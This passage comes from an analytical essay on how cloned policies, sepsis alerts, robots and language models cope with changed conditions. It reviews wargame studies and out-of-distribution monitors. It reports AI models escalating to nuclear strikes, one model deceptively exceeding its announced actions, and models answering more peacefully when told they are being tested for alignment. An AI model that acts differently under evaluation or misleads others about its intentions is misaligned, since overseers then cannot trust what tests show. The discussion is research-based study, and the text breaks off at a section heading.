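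Alerts also rose at most of the larger hospitals in the other three systems, while the change varied at the smaller ones. A nurse can ignore alerts she finds useless, but someone must be able to turn them off for everyone. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that every hospital using such software set up a committee like Michigan's and make it easy for clinicians to report problems.

### Language models and familiar medical patterns

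The original Epic model gave each input a fixed weight, regardless of the other inputs. A language model can, in principle, read an unusual detail and set the usual pattern aside. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using 100 multiple-choice questions called mARC-QA in which a familiar clue points to the wrong answer. The questions test for what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar method after it has stopped being the best one.

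One question describes a patient who was born without a brain, takes blood thinners, and has become less alert. Reduced alertness in someone on blood thinners normally suggests bleeding in the brain, so the tempting answer is to order a head scan. This patient can't have such bleeding, and the right answer is to gather more information. About half of the questions offer that option. They require basic knowledge, and at least two of three physicians had to agree that a medical graduate could reasonably answer each one.

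Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models available in December 2024, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 52% and 48%. When one question gave a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 followed the usual routine of measuring again and suggested using the forehead, with a special cuff it had made up. The models were also overconfident, repeatedly giving the same wrong answers.

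*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, January 2026), from the same group, reports results for newer models that reason at length before answering. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and it, GPT-5.1 and two others performed about as well as the physicians. The comparison included only five physicians, so the human average is uncertain, but the improvement over the older models is large. This is good evidence that systems trained on human text need not fall back on familiar patterns.

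The questions are easier in one respect than the situation the Epic model faced in April 2020, because each contains the fact that breaks the pattern. A careful reader can find the missing brain in the text, but the Epic model had no input that could indicate a pandemic. A language model given only the same vital signs and laboratory results would have had the same problem, though a hospital could have added a sentence about the virus to its input.

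Kim and colleagues suggest that models should hand unusual cases to a clinician. This works only if the model can identify those cases and the clinician handles them better. Shidara and colleagues tested Claude 4.1 Opus repeatedly on the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. It was reliably right on 55% of them and reliably wrong on 25%.

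## Language models as decision-makers in simulated wars

The sepsis programs learned from records of what doctors did, whereas a language model learns mostly from what people wrote. In the case of war, much of that writing is about imagined decisions. Few leaders have had to make a decision under nuclear threat, but theorists, novelists and screenwriters have imagined thousands. Armed forces are already acquiring these models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists six American defense initiatives between November 2024 and July 2025 that explicitly involve language models. One of them, Thunderforge, is meant to draft plans for military operations.

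### From text to decisions

The first stage of a language model's training is behavior cloning on text. The situation is the words so far, the action is the next word, and training lowers the same average logarithmic loss that might be used to train a model to imitate human drivers. This average weights each event by how much people have written about it, not by how often it happened. Many books describe nuclear war between two countries, which has never happened, while a crisis that diplomats settled quietly may get only a few pages.

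Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers also reward models for solving problems with checkable answers. The finished model therefore partly imitates the texts it was trained on and partly does what its trainers rewarded, and outsiders can't easily tell which explains a given decision.

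In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models each played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human feedback, escalated most. Models trained only to imitate text may therefore escalate more than finished products, but this evidence comes from one model, which may also have been worse at following the game's rules.

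Also in 2024, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts. The experts, in 21 teams, advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new automated weapon, then chose a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while for GPT-4 the number was 8. The models were more likely to escalate than the experts in the first round, and GPT-3.5 tended to let the weapon fire automatically.

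Lamparth and colleagues also had each model write a discussion among the advisers, who agreed with each other in what the paper calls "farcical harmony". Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Both models are now obsolete, but few later experiments have included human experts, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) still describes systematic comparisons as scarce.

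### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a longer and harsher test in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

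1. Each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and privately chose an action. The two did not have to match.
3. Both actions took effect at once. The side that had escalated further usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap.
4. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

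A large enough lead in territory ended the game. The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see, adapting the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, an American Cold War nuclear strategist.

| Value | Option | Use in the 21 games |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from surrender to a symbolic gesture | Never |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions | 45 times, 6.9% of actions |
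| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | This level or higher in every game |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | This level or higher in 95% of games |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender | This level or higher in 76% of games |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers | 3 times |

The one game without a nuclear strike was GPT-5.2 against itself. It lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling, although one side slowly lost territory throughout. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

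Comparing the models' signals with their actions showed how they misled each other. At low levels, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. But when it chose an action between 200 and 500 on the ladder, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time, and its opponents did not learn to expect this.

Two of the three all-out attacks resulted from the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but he states in the main text that it did not. Gemini chose the third all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike first.

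Payne finds the absence of any concession "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. A player gained ground by escalating further than its opponent, and the score did not include deaths. One briefing said that backing down would make the models' allies defect, and another said that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A player that followed these instructions would seldom have had a reason to concede. Still, real leaders hear similar arguments from their advisers, and it is striking that no model tried even a symbolic gesture when it was losing anyway.

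### What a deadline changed

In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the model with more territory at that point won. The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
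| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when it was losing. The highest level it reached in a game was typically 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it was typically 900. There were few games, and the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects. But the change is very large, and it makes sense because a side that is behind when time runs out loses under the rules.

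GPT-5.2's opponents made a mistake that resembles Israel's in 1973. In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly announced stronger actions than it took. On turn 19, Gemini cited this record and forecast an all-out conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead launched a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

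The forecasting model faced a concept shift. The opponent's record looked the same as before, but the right conclusion from it had changed because time was running out. The deadline signaled the change, and it had been in the briefing from the start. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat.

### Whether the models copied the Cold War

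Payne's two leaders closely resemble John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. One is a young, Harvard-educated president, and the other is a party leader of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures. A critic could object that the models recognized the Cold War and acted it out. Payne gives three replies:

- Some historical setting is useful, because a crisis unlike anything in the training text would test a different and less relevant ability.
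- The models played both sides, and each kept its own style whichever side it had.
- The same setting produced three very different styles. Models that copied the Cold War should all have managed escalation carefully and stopped short of nuclear use.

The last reply is right about what leaders did. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with concessions on both sides. Payne's models never made concessions of that kind, so if they were imitating anything, it was not what leaders did in past crises.

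However, this does not rule out imitation of what people wrote. Kahn's original ladder had 44 rungs, and Payne notes that much Cold War strategic writing treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. A model that had learned from this literature might well act as Claude did, escalating to threats against cities but stopping short of all-out war. The differences between the models are also consistent with imitation, because their developers probably used different texts and certainly trained them differently afterwards. Having the models play both sides shows only that they did not assign fixed roles to "America" and "Russia".

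Alternatively, the models may mostly have worked out what the rules rewarded, which would explain the effect of deadlines better than imitation does. Payne could test this with a version of the game in which the rules sometimes reward concessions. If the models still never conceded, their training would be the more likely cause.

An experiment run in different languages provides some evidence that written culture influences models' decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a fictional board game. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was certain to win even without a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs of this version and in none of the Japanese runs.

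Touchent then varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. When the question was in English, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time if told to write out its reasoning in English and 37% of the time if told to write it in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often included moral objections to killing, a subject kept out of the prompt.

The rules were the same in every language, so a model that based its decision only on the rules would have made the same choice each time. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims. This is plausible, but French also reduced Claude Sonnet's pointless launches to zero, so the memory of Hiroshima can't be the whole explanation. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. One of them, GPT-5.2, launched in at least 93% of runs in each language, although it had been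 restrained in Payne's open-ended games. In Touchent's game, the decision always came in the final round, which may have had the same effect on GPT-5.2 as Payne's deadlines.

### The effect of a few words

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 newer models. The prompt made each model the leader of a country deciding whether to start a war, and described five factors as high or low, giving 32 combinations. The factors were the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times per combination. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values." The two rounds produced 12,800 judgments.

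The sentence lowered average willingness by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29. All 20 models became less willing, by between 5 and 27 points. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This shift occurred mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. On average, there was no clear sign that they gave more weight to civilians.

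Chupilkin concludes only that the models' answers depend on whether they are told about a test, not that the models were deceiving anyone. A developer who openly tests a model's values may therefore see a more peaceful model than a general staff would get. Without the sentence, the average score was about 21 out of 100, which suggests considerable reluctance. Chupilkin's prompt has no opponent and no territory to win, so the contrast with Payne's games supports the view that the rules of those games caused much of the escalation.

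Elbaum and Panter had already tried to use this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They ran Rivera's game ten times per setting with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of an unwanted response | 28% |
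| Lower the temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation first | 57% |

They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. The results show that a careless setup can make a model look more dangerous than it has to be. But the nations still escalated over the 14 days even under the best settings, and a user who wants an aggressive plan can also change the prompt. The choice of model also matters. In Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, all three models attacked civilian targets, but Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per crisis, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini 2.5.

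### Algorithmic doctrinal reinforcement

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Payne's paper. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to the Newsweek report *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iran kept fighting, and the war had not ended nine months later. Iran also effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil.

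In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, argues that military AI hardened existing doctrine and left the attackers unprepared for Iran's response. The article describes a loop with five stages:

1. **Doctrine input.** Planners build their assumptions into the system, for example that an enemy will behave as it has before.
2. **AI training.** The historical data reflect the same assumptions, so the system seems to confirm them.
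3. **Filtered output.** The system does generate unlikely scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores and puts them in annexes.
4. **Reinforcement.** Busy commanders accept results that agree with doctrine, and their acceptance strengthens the original assumptions.
5. **Attention-gating failure.** The system ranks scenarios by confidence and by what the user seems to want, so the unlikely but serious ones never reach the people who decide.

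Srivatsan adds that language models tend to agree with their users, which would make each stage of the loop worse. Parts of this argument are well founded. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) had warned commanders that AI systems often fail in settings unlike their training data, and that operators can't always tell when performance declines. The evidence that the whole loop operated in Iran is much weaker.

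Srivatsan's first example is a missile strike on a school in Minab on the opening day. The article attributes the strike to satellite images from when the site was still a Revolutionary Guard complex. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children, and that media accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also writes that the site had changed and the military had not updated its record of it. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the exact role of AI is still unclear.

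Srivatsan therefore seems to be right about the old data. But an outdated entry in a target list is a different problem from rigid doctrine. The error did not depend on any assumption about Iran's strategy, and a staff working from paper files could have made it too.

The second example is speed. Srivatsan says that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour, too many for people to review properly. O'Connor's figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is also about 42 an hour, but it refers to targets that American and Israeli forces struck, not ones AI suggested. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent on each target. One officer reviewing 42 an hour would have less than a minute and a half for each, while 50 officers sharing the work would have more than an hour.

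The argument depends most on the claim that AI had rated the Hormuz blockade unlikely. O'Connor confirms the blockade but not the rating. Srivatsan writes that the planning tools labeled such scenarios "Low Confidence" and moved them to annexes, but cites only a blog post from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. This is a specific claim about secret briefings, and no official document or major news report cited here supports it.

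Former officials who spoke to O'Connor say instead that the systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do. Steven Feldstein, a former senior State Department official, thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. The view of Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on protecting civilians, is closer to Srivatsan's. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he says AI that simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

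Armies have been through much the same loop without any AI. In 1973, Israel's analysts kept to the Concept despite many warnings. So the surprise in Iran cannot by itself show that software was to blame. To establish the hypothesis, researchers would need evidence of several kinds:

- **The prewar briefings.** These would show how likely the systems rated a closure of the strait and whether commanders saw the rating. If the rating was high and leaders ignored it, the hypothesis fails for this war.
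- **Estimates that analysts made without AI in the same months.** If these also dismissed a closure, the software added little.
- **A controlled wargame.** Staffs with and without the system would face an opponent who departs from past behavior. The hypothesis predicts that the staffs with AI would consider fewer surprises and react later.
- **A test for flattery.** The system would receive the same intelligence under commanders with different stated preferences. Since one sentence changed the answers of all 20 of Chupilkin's models, a change in the ranking would be no great surprise.
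- **Results over time.** The loop requires that repeated use narrows the range of scenarios, which no single test can show.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) suggests that language models need not miss such events. The study gave models only the information available at each point in the early weeks of the 2026 war and asked them to predict what would happen. They often reasoned well about deterrence and material limits, and were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics among many parties. Closing a shipping route is largely a matter of economics and logistics. But these models were assessing a war that had already begun, and they were not part of a military briefing system, where most of the filtering Srivatsan describes would take place.

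## Which signs of new conditions were missed, and why

In the simulated wars, the briefing included the deadline from the first turn, yet the models forecast their opponents' moves as if it made no difference. In most of the other cases, evidence of the change also existed before the worst damage. The table sorts some of these novelty signals by kind and by what happened to them. "Not collected" means that the decision-maker, human or machine, never received the signal. "Explained away" means that people had the signal but settled on a harmless explanation for it. "Understood, not acted on" means that the signal was understood but the response was too weak or absent.

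| Case | Signal | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1904–14 | Observers' reports on trenches and hidden guns | Direct report | Explained away |
| Germany, 1916 | Contradictory reports from the Somme | Disagreement between sources | Acted on within months |
| France, 1917 | News that the Germans had Nivelle's plan | Direct report | Understood, not acted on |
| France, 1940 | Armengaud's account of the Polish campaign | Direct report | Explained away |
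| Israel, 1973 | Ferries and bridges beside the canal | Direct report | Explained away |
| Israel, 1973 | Calls that Zeira's listening devices could have picked up | Direct report | Not collected |
| Israel, 1973 | A second intelligence estimate | Disagreement between sources | Not collected |
| Israel, 1973 | Details of the Sagger missile | Direct report | Understood, not acted on |
| Israel, 1973 | Tank losses in Sinai | Unexpected outcome | Acted on after 8 October |
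| Lee's drone | Uncertainty alarm before 27 crashes | Jump in alerts | Not collected; the alarm was inactive |
| Waymo, blackout | A growing queue of confirmation requests | Jump in help requests | Acted on late |
| Waymo, school buses | A car that drove on past a bus | Unexpected outcome | Acted on within six weeks |
| Waymo, flood | Water that the car's sensors detected | Direct report | Understood, not acted on |
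| Sepsis, 2020 | News of a new virus | Direct report | Not collected; the model had no input for it |
| Sepsis, 2020 | Nurses' complaints about too many alerts | Jump in alerts | Acted on within four weeks |
| Simulated wars | The deadline in the briefing | Direct report | Understood, not acted on |

Armies usually received the signs of new conditions but misread them, while software more often had no way to receive them. People eventually acted on four of the five signs that were unexpected outcomes or jumps in alerts or requests, but none of the nine direct reports changed a decision in time. This is partly because burning tanks are harder to explain away than a report. The comparison is also biased against reports, because an army that heeds one may prevent the disaster that would have put the report in the table.

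### How staffs explained reports away

Britain sent an unusually large number of officers to watch the Russo-Japanese War. Philip Towle, quoted in Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, thinks the British tried harder to learn from it than from any other foreign war. But he also thinks most observers drew conclusions that suited their existing beliefs and the interests of their own branch of the army. Sir Ian Hamilton's conclusions depended on both his career and where he was during the war. He had run the army's School of Musketry, and he did not see the Japanese infantry who died on the barbed wire at Port Arthur.

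People also commonly rely on past behavior when they dismiss a signal or don't have one. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) describes how the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days in 1962 because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles on the island, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

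A staff can also accept a report without changing its plan. According to Weapons and Warfare, after French airmen reported German armor in the Ardennes in May 1940, most Allied bombers kept flying to northern Belgium to slow the advance there.

### What tests on recorded demonstrations measure

Engineers usually test a cloned policy on demonstrations kept out of training, comparing its action in each recorded situation with the human's. A good score means that the policy matches what people did in those situations. It can't show how the policy performs in situations the demonstrators never entered, or whether the human's action is still the right one.

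Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared such scores with results on a real robot. Four kinds of policy learned to make a low-cost arm pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling scored 82 trained versions on 25 held-out demonstrations, then ran them on the arm 930 times in total. The group of policies with the lowest error on the demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

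In 96% of those attempts, the arm never left its resting position. This failure could not appear in the held-out demonstrations, because the human had always moved. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of each demonstration and retrained the policies, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The held-out scores did not reflect this improvement and were slightly worse, although the two sets of recordings were not strictly comparable.

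Part of the mismatch comes from how Cowling scored the policies. The worst performer had to predict only the next 24 steps, while another had to predict 100, which is harder. But two policies that both predicted the next 50 steps had nearly equal error, yet one succeeded 38% of the time and the other 73%. Almost all the gap came from attempts in which the arm never started. When the arm did start, held-out error predicted the weaker policy's success well. Held-out tests measure skill, but only in situations like those the demonstrators met.

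An army has the same problem if it grades units on how closely they follow the manual. It might have given Lafontaine good marks for his careful preparations at Sedan.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A monitor that runs alongside the policy might catch what these tests miss. One kind measures how far the current situation is from the training data. Son, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, use this method for a robot arm that works near people:

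1. A neural network converts every demonstrated observation into a list of numbers, $z_i$. Similar observations get similar lists.
2. During operation, the same network converts the current observation into $z_t$.
3. The program finds the closest demonstrated observation and computes the squared distance to it:

$$\delta(z_t) = \min_i \lVert z_t - z_i \rVert^2$$

4. If $\delta$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program treats the situation as out of distribution.

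Engineers often choose the threshold by a method called conformal prediction. In the version that *MOON* uses for its lost-robot alarm, they let the policy complete $n$ ordinary runs, record the highest score in each, and sort these scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate they will accept. With 50 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 46th score. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, if it takes place under the same conditions as the other 50. This limit may not hold when conditions have changed, which is when a monitor matters most.

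Engineers can also compare several models trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the demonstrations make the right action clear and to diverge elsewhere, so a wide spread suggests an unfamiliar situation. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe this as the long-standing default, but one that takes a lot of computation because every model has to run. A method that takes less computation uses two networks. One has fixed random settings, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on familiar data, but their outputs differ on unfamiliar data.

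All of these methods measure unfamiliarity, which is different from danger. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, ran a simulated robot arm 1,400 times with altered lighting, camera angles, instructions or object layouts. Their detector recognized 84.57% of the altered situations from the first image and instruction, and wrongly flagged 6.20% of ordinary ones. But the robot succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered runs, so an operator who stopped it whenever something looked new would have interrupted many successful runs.

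Models also make the opposite error of treating something new as familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors measure a model's uncertainty, or distance in its internal features, rather than whether an input is out of distribution. A model can be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a familiar object and confident about a strange object that closely resembles a familiar one. They found that larger models and more data do not remove the problem.

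### Predicting failure instead

Recent monitors for robots are therefore designed to predict failure itself. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals. It checks whether recent observations are unfamiliar, using the pair of networks described above. It also draws many possible next movements from the policy and measures how scattered they are. Movements scattered everywhere probably mean that the policy has no good options, while two tight groups, left and right around an obstacle, mean that it has two. The monitor adds up each signal over a short period and raises an alarm only when both are high.

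After each action, Zhu and colleagues instead compute a risk score from the type of change, the robot's movements so far and the policy's internal state. The table shows how much the alarm rule matters in both studies.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues: both signals high | 91% | 35% |
| Römer and colleagues: either signal high | 100% | 95% |
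| Zhu and colleagues: risk above 0.5 at the 60th action | 71% | 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues: risk above 0.5 at any time up to then | 84% | 51% |

The two studies used different robots and tasks, so the rules can be compared only within each study. The last row is closer to what an operator would experience, since a person watching the robot sees every alarm, not just the score at one chosen moment.

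These monitors also become less reliable when conditions change. Xu and colleagues trained theirs only on successful runs, and the best versions averaged about 74% accuracy on real robots, where guessing would score 50%. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most versions did worse in new ones, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones.

A monitor that learns from past failures has much the same weakness as the policy it monitors, because past examples help only if new failures resemble them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitors warn before a failure occurs. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one whose alarms came as often in successful runs as before failures would score 20. A monitor that checked whether the robot's internal state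 was closer to past failures or to past successes scored 71.2 on familiar tasks but 15.9 on tasks that required a new skill. The paper's own monitor, trained on the moments leading up to failures, fell from 67.8 to 39.0.

### Adding outcomes

None of these monitors can detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs stay the same. Comparing several models does not help either. If they all learned from June's recordings, they will all classify the right turn on red as correct in July. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), researchers relabeled fraudulent transactions as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, but left the transactions themselves unchanged. Their monitor detected no change in any of five periods.

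Outcomes solve this problem, at the price of a delay. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, splits a change into two parts. Let $X$ be the situation, $Y$ the outcome, and $Z$ a label that marks an example as old or recent. Then

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the situation alone reveals whether an example is old or recent. The second measures how much the outcome adds to this. One program predicts the label from $X$, another predicts it from $X$ and $Y$, and the difference in their performance estimates the second term. At the commuter's junction, images from late June and early July look alike, so the first term is close to zero. But turning right on red now leads to tickets, so the outcome helps date the example and the second term is positive.

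Oda tested the method on simulated data that changed after 10,000 examples. A detector that used only inputs detected a covariate shift within about 1,000 examples but missed every concept shift. Oda's method found and correctly classified every change, with no false alarms in 40 runs. Its speed in detecting concept shifts depended on when outcomes arrived, and a peacetime army may wait decades for them. Detection typically took 1,300 examples, but 2,300 when outcomes arrived 1,000 examples late and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late.

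### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is new, and that a detector catches 95% of new situations and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 situations:

- 100 are new, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are ordinary, and it flags 4,995 of them.
- It raises 5,090 alarms in total, and 95 are right, or 1.9%.

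The general formula, which Podolinsky and colleagues use for robot failures, is

$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\, t}{\pi\, t + (1-\pi)\, f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of situations that are new, $t$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of ordinary situations that it wrongly flags. For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Catching every new situation instead of 95% would barely help.

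Published tests can hide this problem because they include many failures. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 46% of the altered runs failed, so about 83% of the alarms at the 60th action were correct. If only 1 run in 100 failed, about 5% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Hospitals have this problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases and 12.4% of the others, so 14.5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. When the researchers assessed predictions hour by hour, as a clinician would see them, only 4% of the alerts were correct. Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for a while after a false one. In the study, silencing alerts this way made the model little better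 than chance, because an early false alert could silence a later correct one.

Clinicians often dismiss warnings when most are false alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which they overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions, and evidence that the more alerts they received per patient, the less attention they paid to each. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because someone who dismisses every alarm in the worked example will be right 98% of the time and may earn a reputation for good judgment, as Zeira did in the spring of 1973.

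Whether to ignore an alarm also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With 1.9% of alarms right, responding to every one makes sense if missing a real change would do more than about 54 times as much harm as responding. A nurse's second look at a patient easily meets this test, but it is much less clear whether something as costly as a full Israeli mobilization does. Noisy alarms can still be worth having. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts, though hospitals that install them may also be improving care in other ways.

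Staff can learn more from the number of alarms than from any single alarm. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert more than doubled in spring 2020. With more than 6,000 patients, chance would usually change that share by less than one percentage point.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter argued in her 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that warning signs are easy to read correctly once the outcome is known. She called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them "noise." American officials had plenty of signals, but they could not tell which pieces of information those were until the attack.

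The objection applies well to the Ardennes in March 1940. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* describes the French intelligence as ambiguous, and a report of bridging equipment near Luxembourg did not prove where the main attack would come. The article also mentions the opposite mistake, made in June 1944, when German commanders took weeks to accept that the Normandy landings were the real invasion and not a diversion from an attack at Calais. Their suspicion of a trick hurt them, though the same suspicion might have saved the French in 1940.

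Wohlstetter's objection is weaker when decision-makers blocked the signal themselves, as Zeira did by leaving the listening devices off. It is also weaker once fighting has begun. By the morning of 8 October 1973, Israeli commanders in Sinai had two days of tank losses to consider.

Some people read the signals correctly at the time, including Armengaud in 1939 and Sharon when he learned of the bridges at the canal. Their example shows that the right reading was possible. But a large army contains officers with almost every opinion, and historians remember the ones who turned out to be right and are unlikely to mention an officer who confidently predicted a war that never came.

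### What a fair test would need

Studying only failures makes ordinary habits look disastrous. Suppose a staff dismisses a warning in each of 100 crises and is wrong in five. A historian who studies only those five will find a dismissed warning in each, and may conclude that dismissing warnings leads to disaster, even though the same habit led to the right decision in the other 95.

A fair test would therefore count the warnings that came to nothing. Israel received 11 warnings of an attack in September 1973, but that number means little without the count for September 1972, when no war followed. The test would also need cases in which old methods worked under apparently new conditions. The wars described above provide a few, including Israeli tank gunnery on the Golan Heights and the French defense at Gembloux. The people who judge the signals should not know the outcome. Researchers could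 give them undated intelligence files from quiet years and war years and ask which ones justify an alarm.

False alarms are hard to count, however, because a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If an army mobilizes after a warning and the enemy calls off the attack, the correct warning looks like a mistake. Conversely, the riskier an attack seems, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. Brenner calls this Handel's paradox. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they considered such an attack too improbable.

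A fair test is easier with robots and robotaxis because their logs can record every alarm and every uneventful trip. Cowling could count all 930 attempts. But outsiders need access to such records. Without Waymo's count of stalled cars, nobody outside the company can work out how often its rule for dark traffic signals failed in the San Francisco blackout.

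## Which ways of adapting worked

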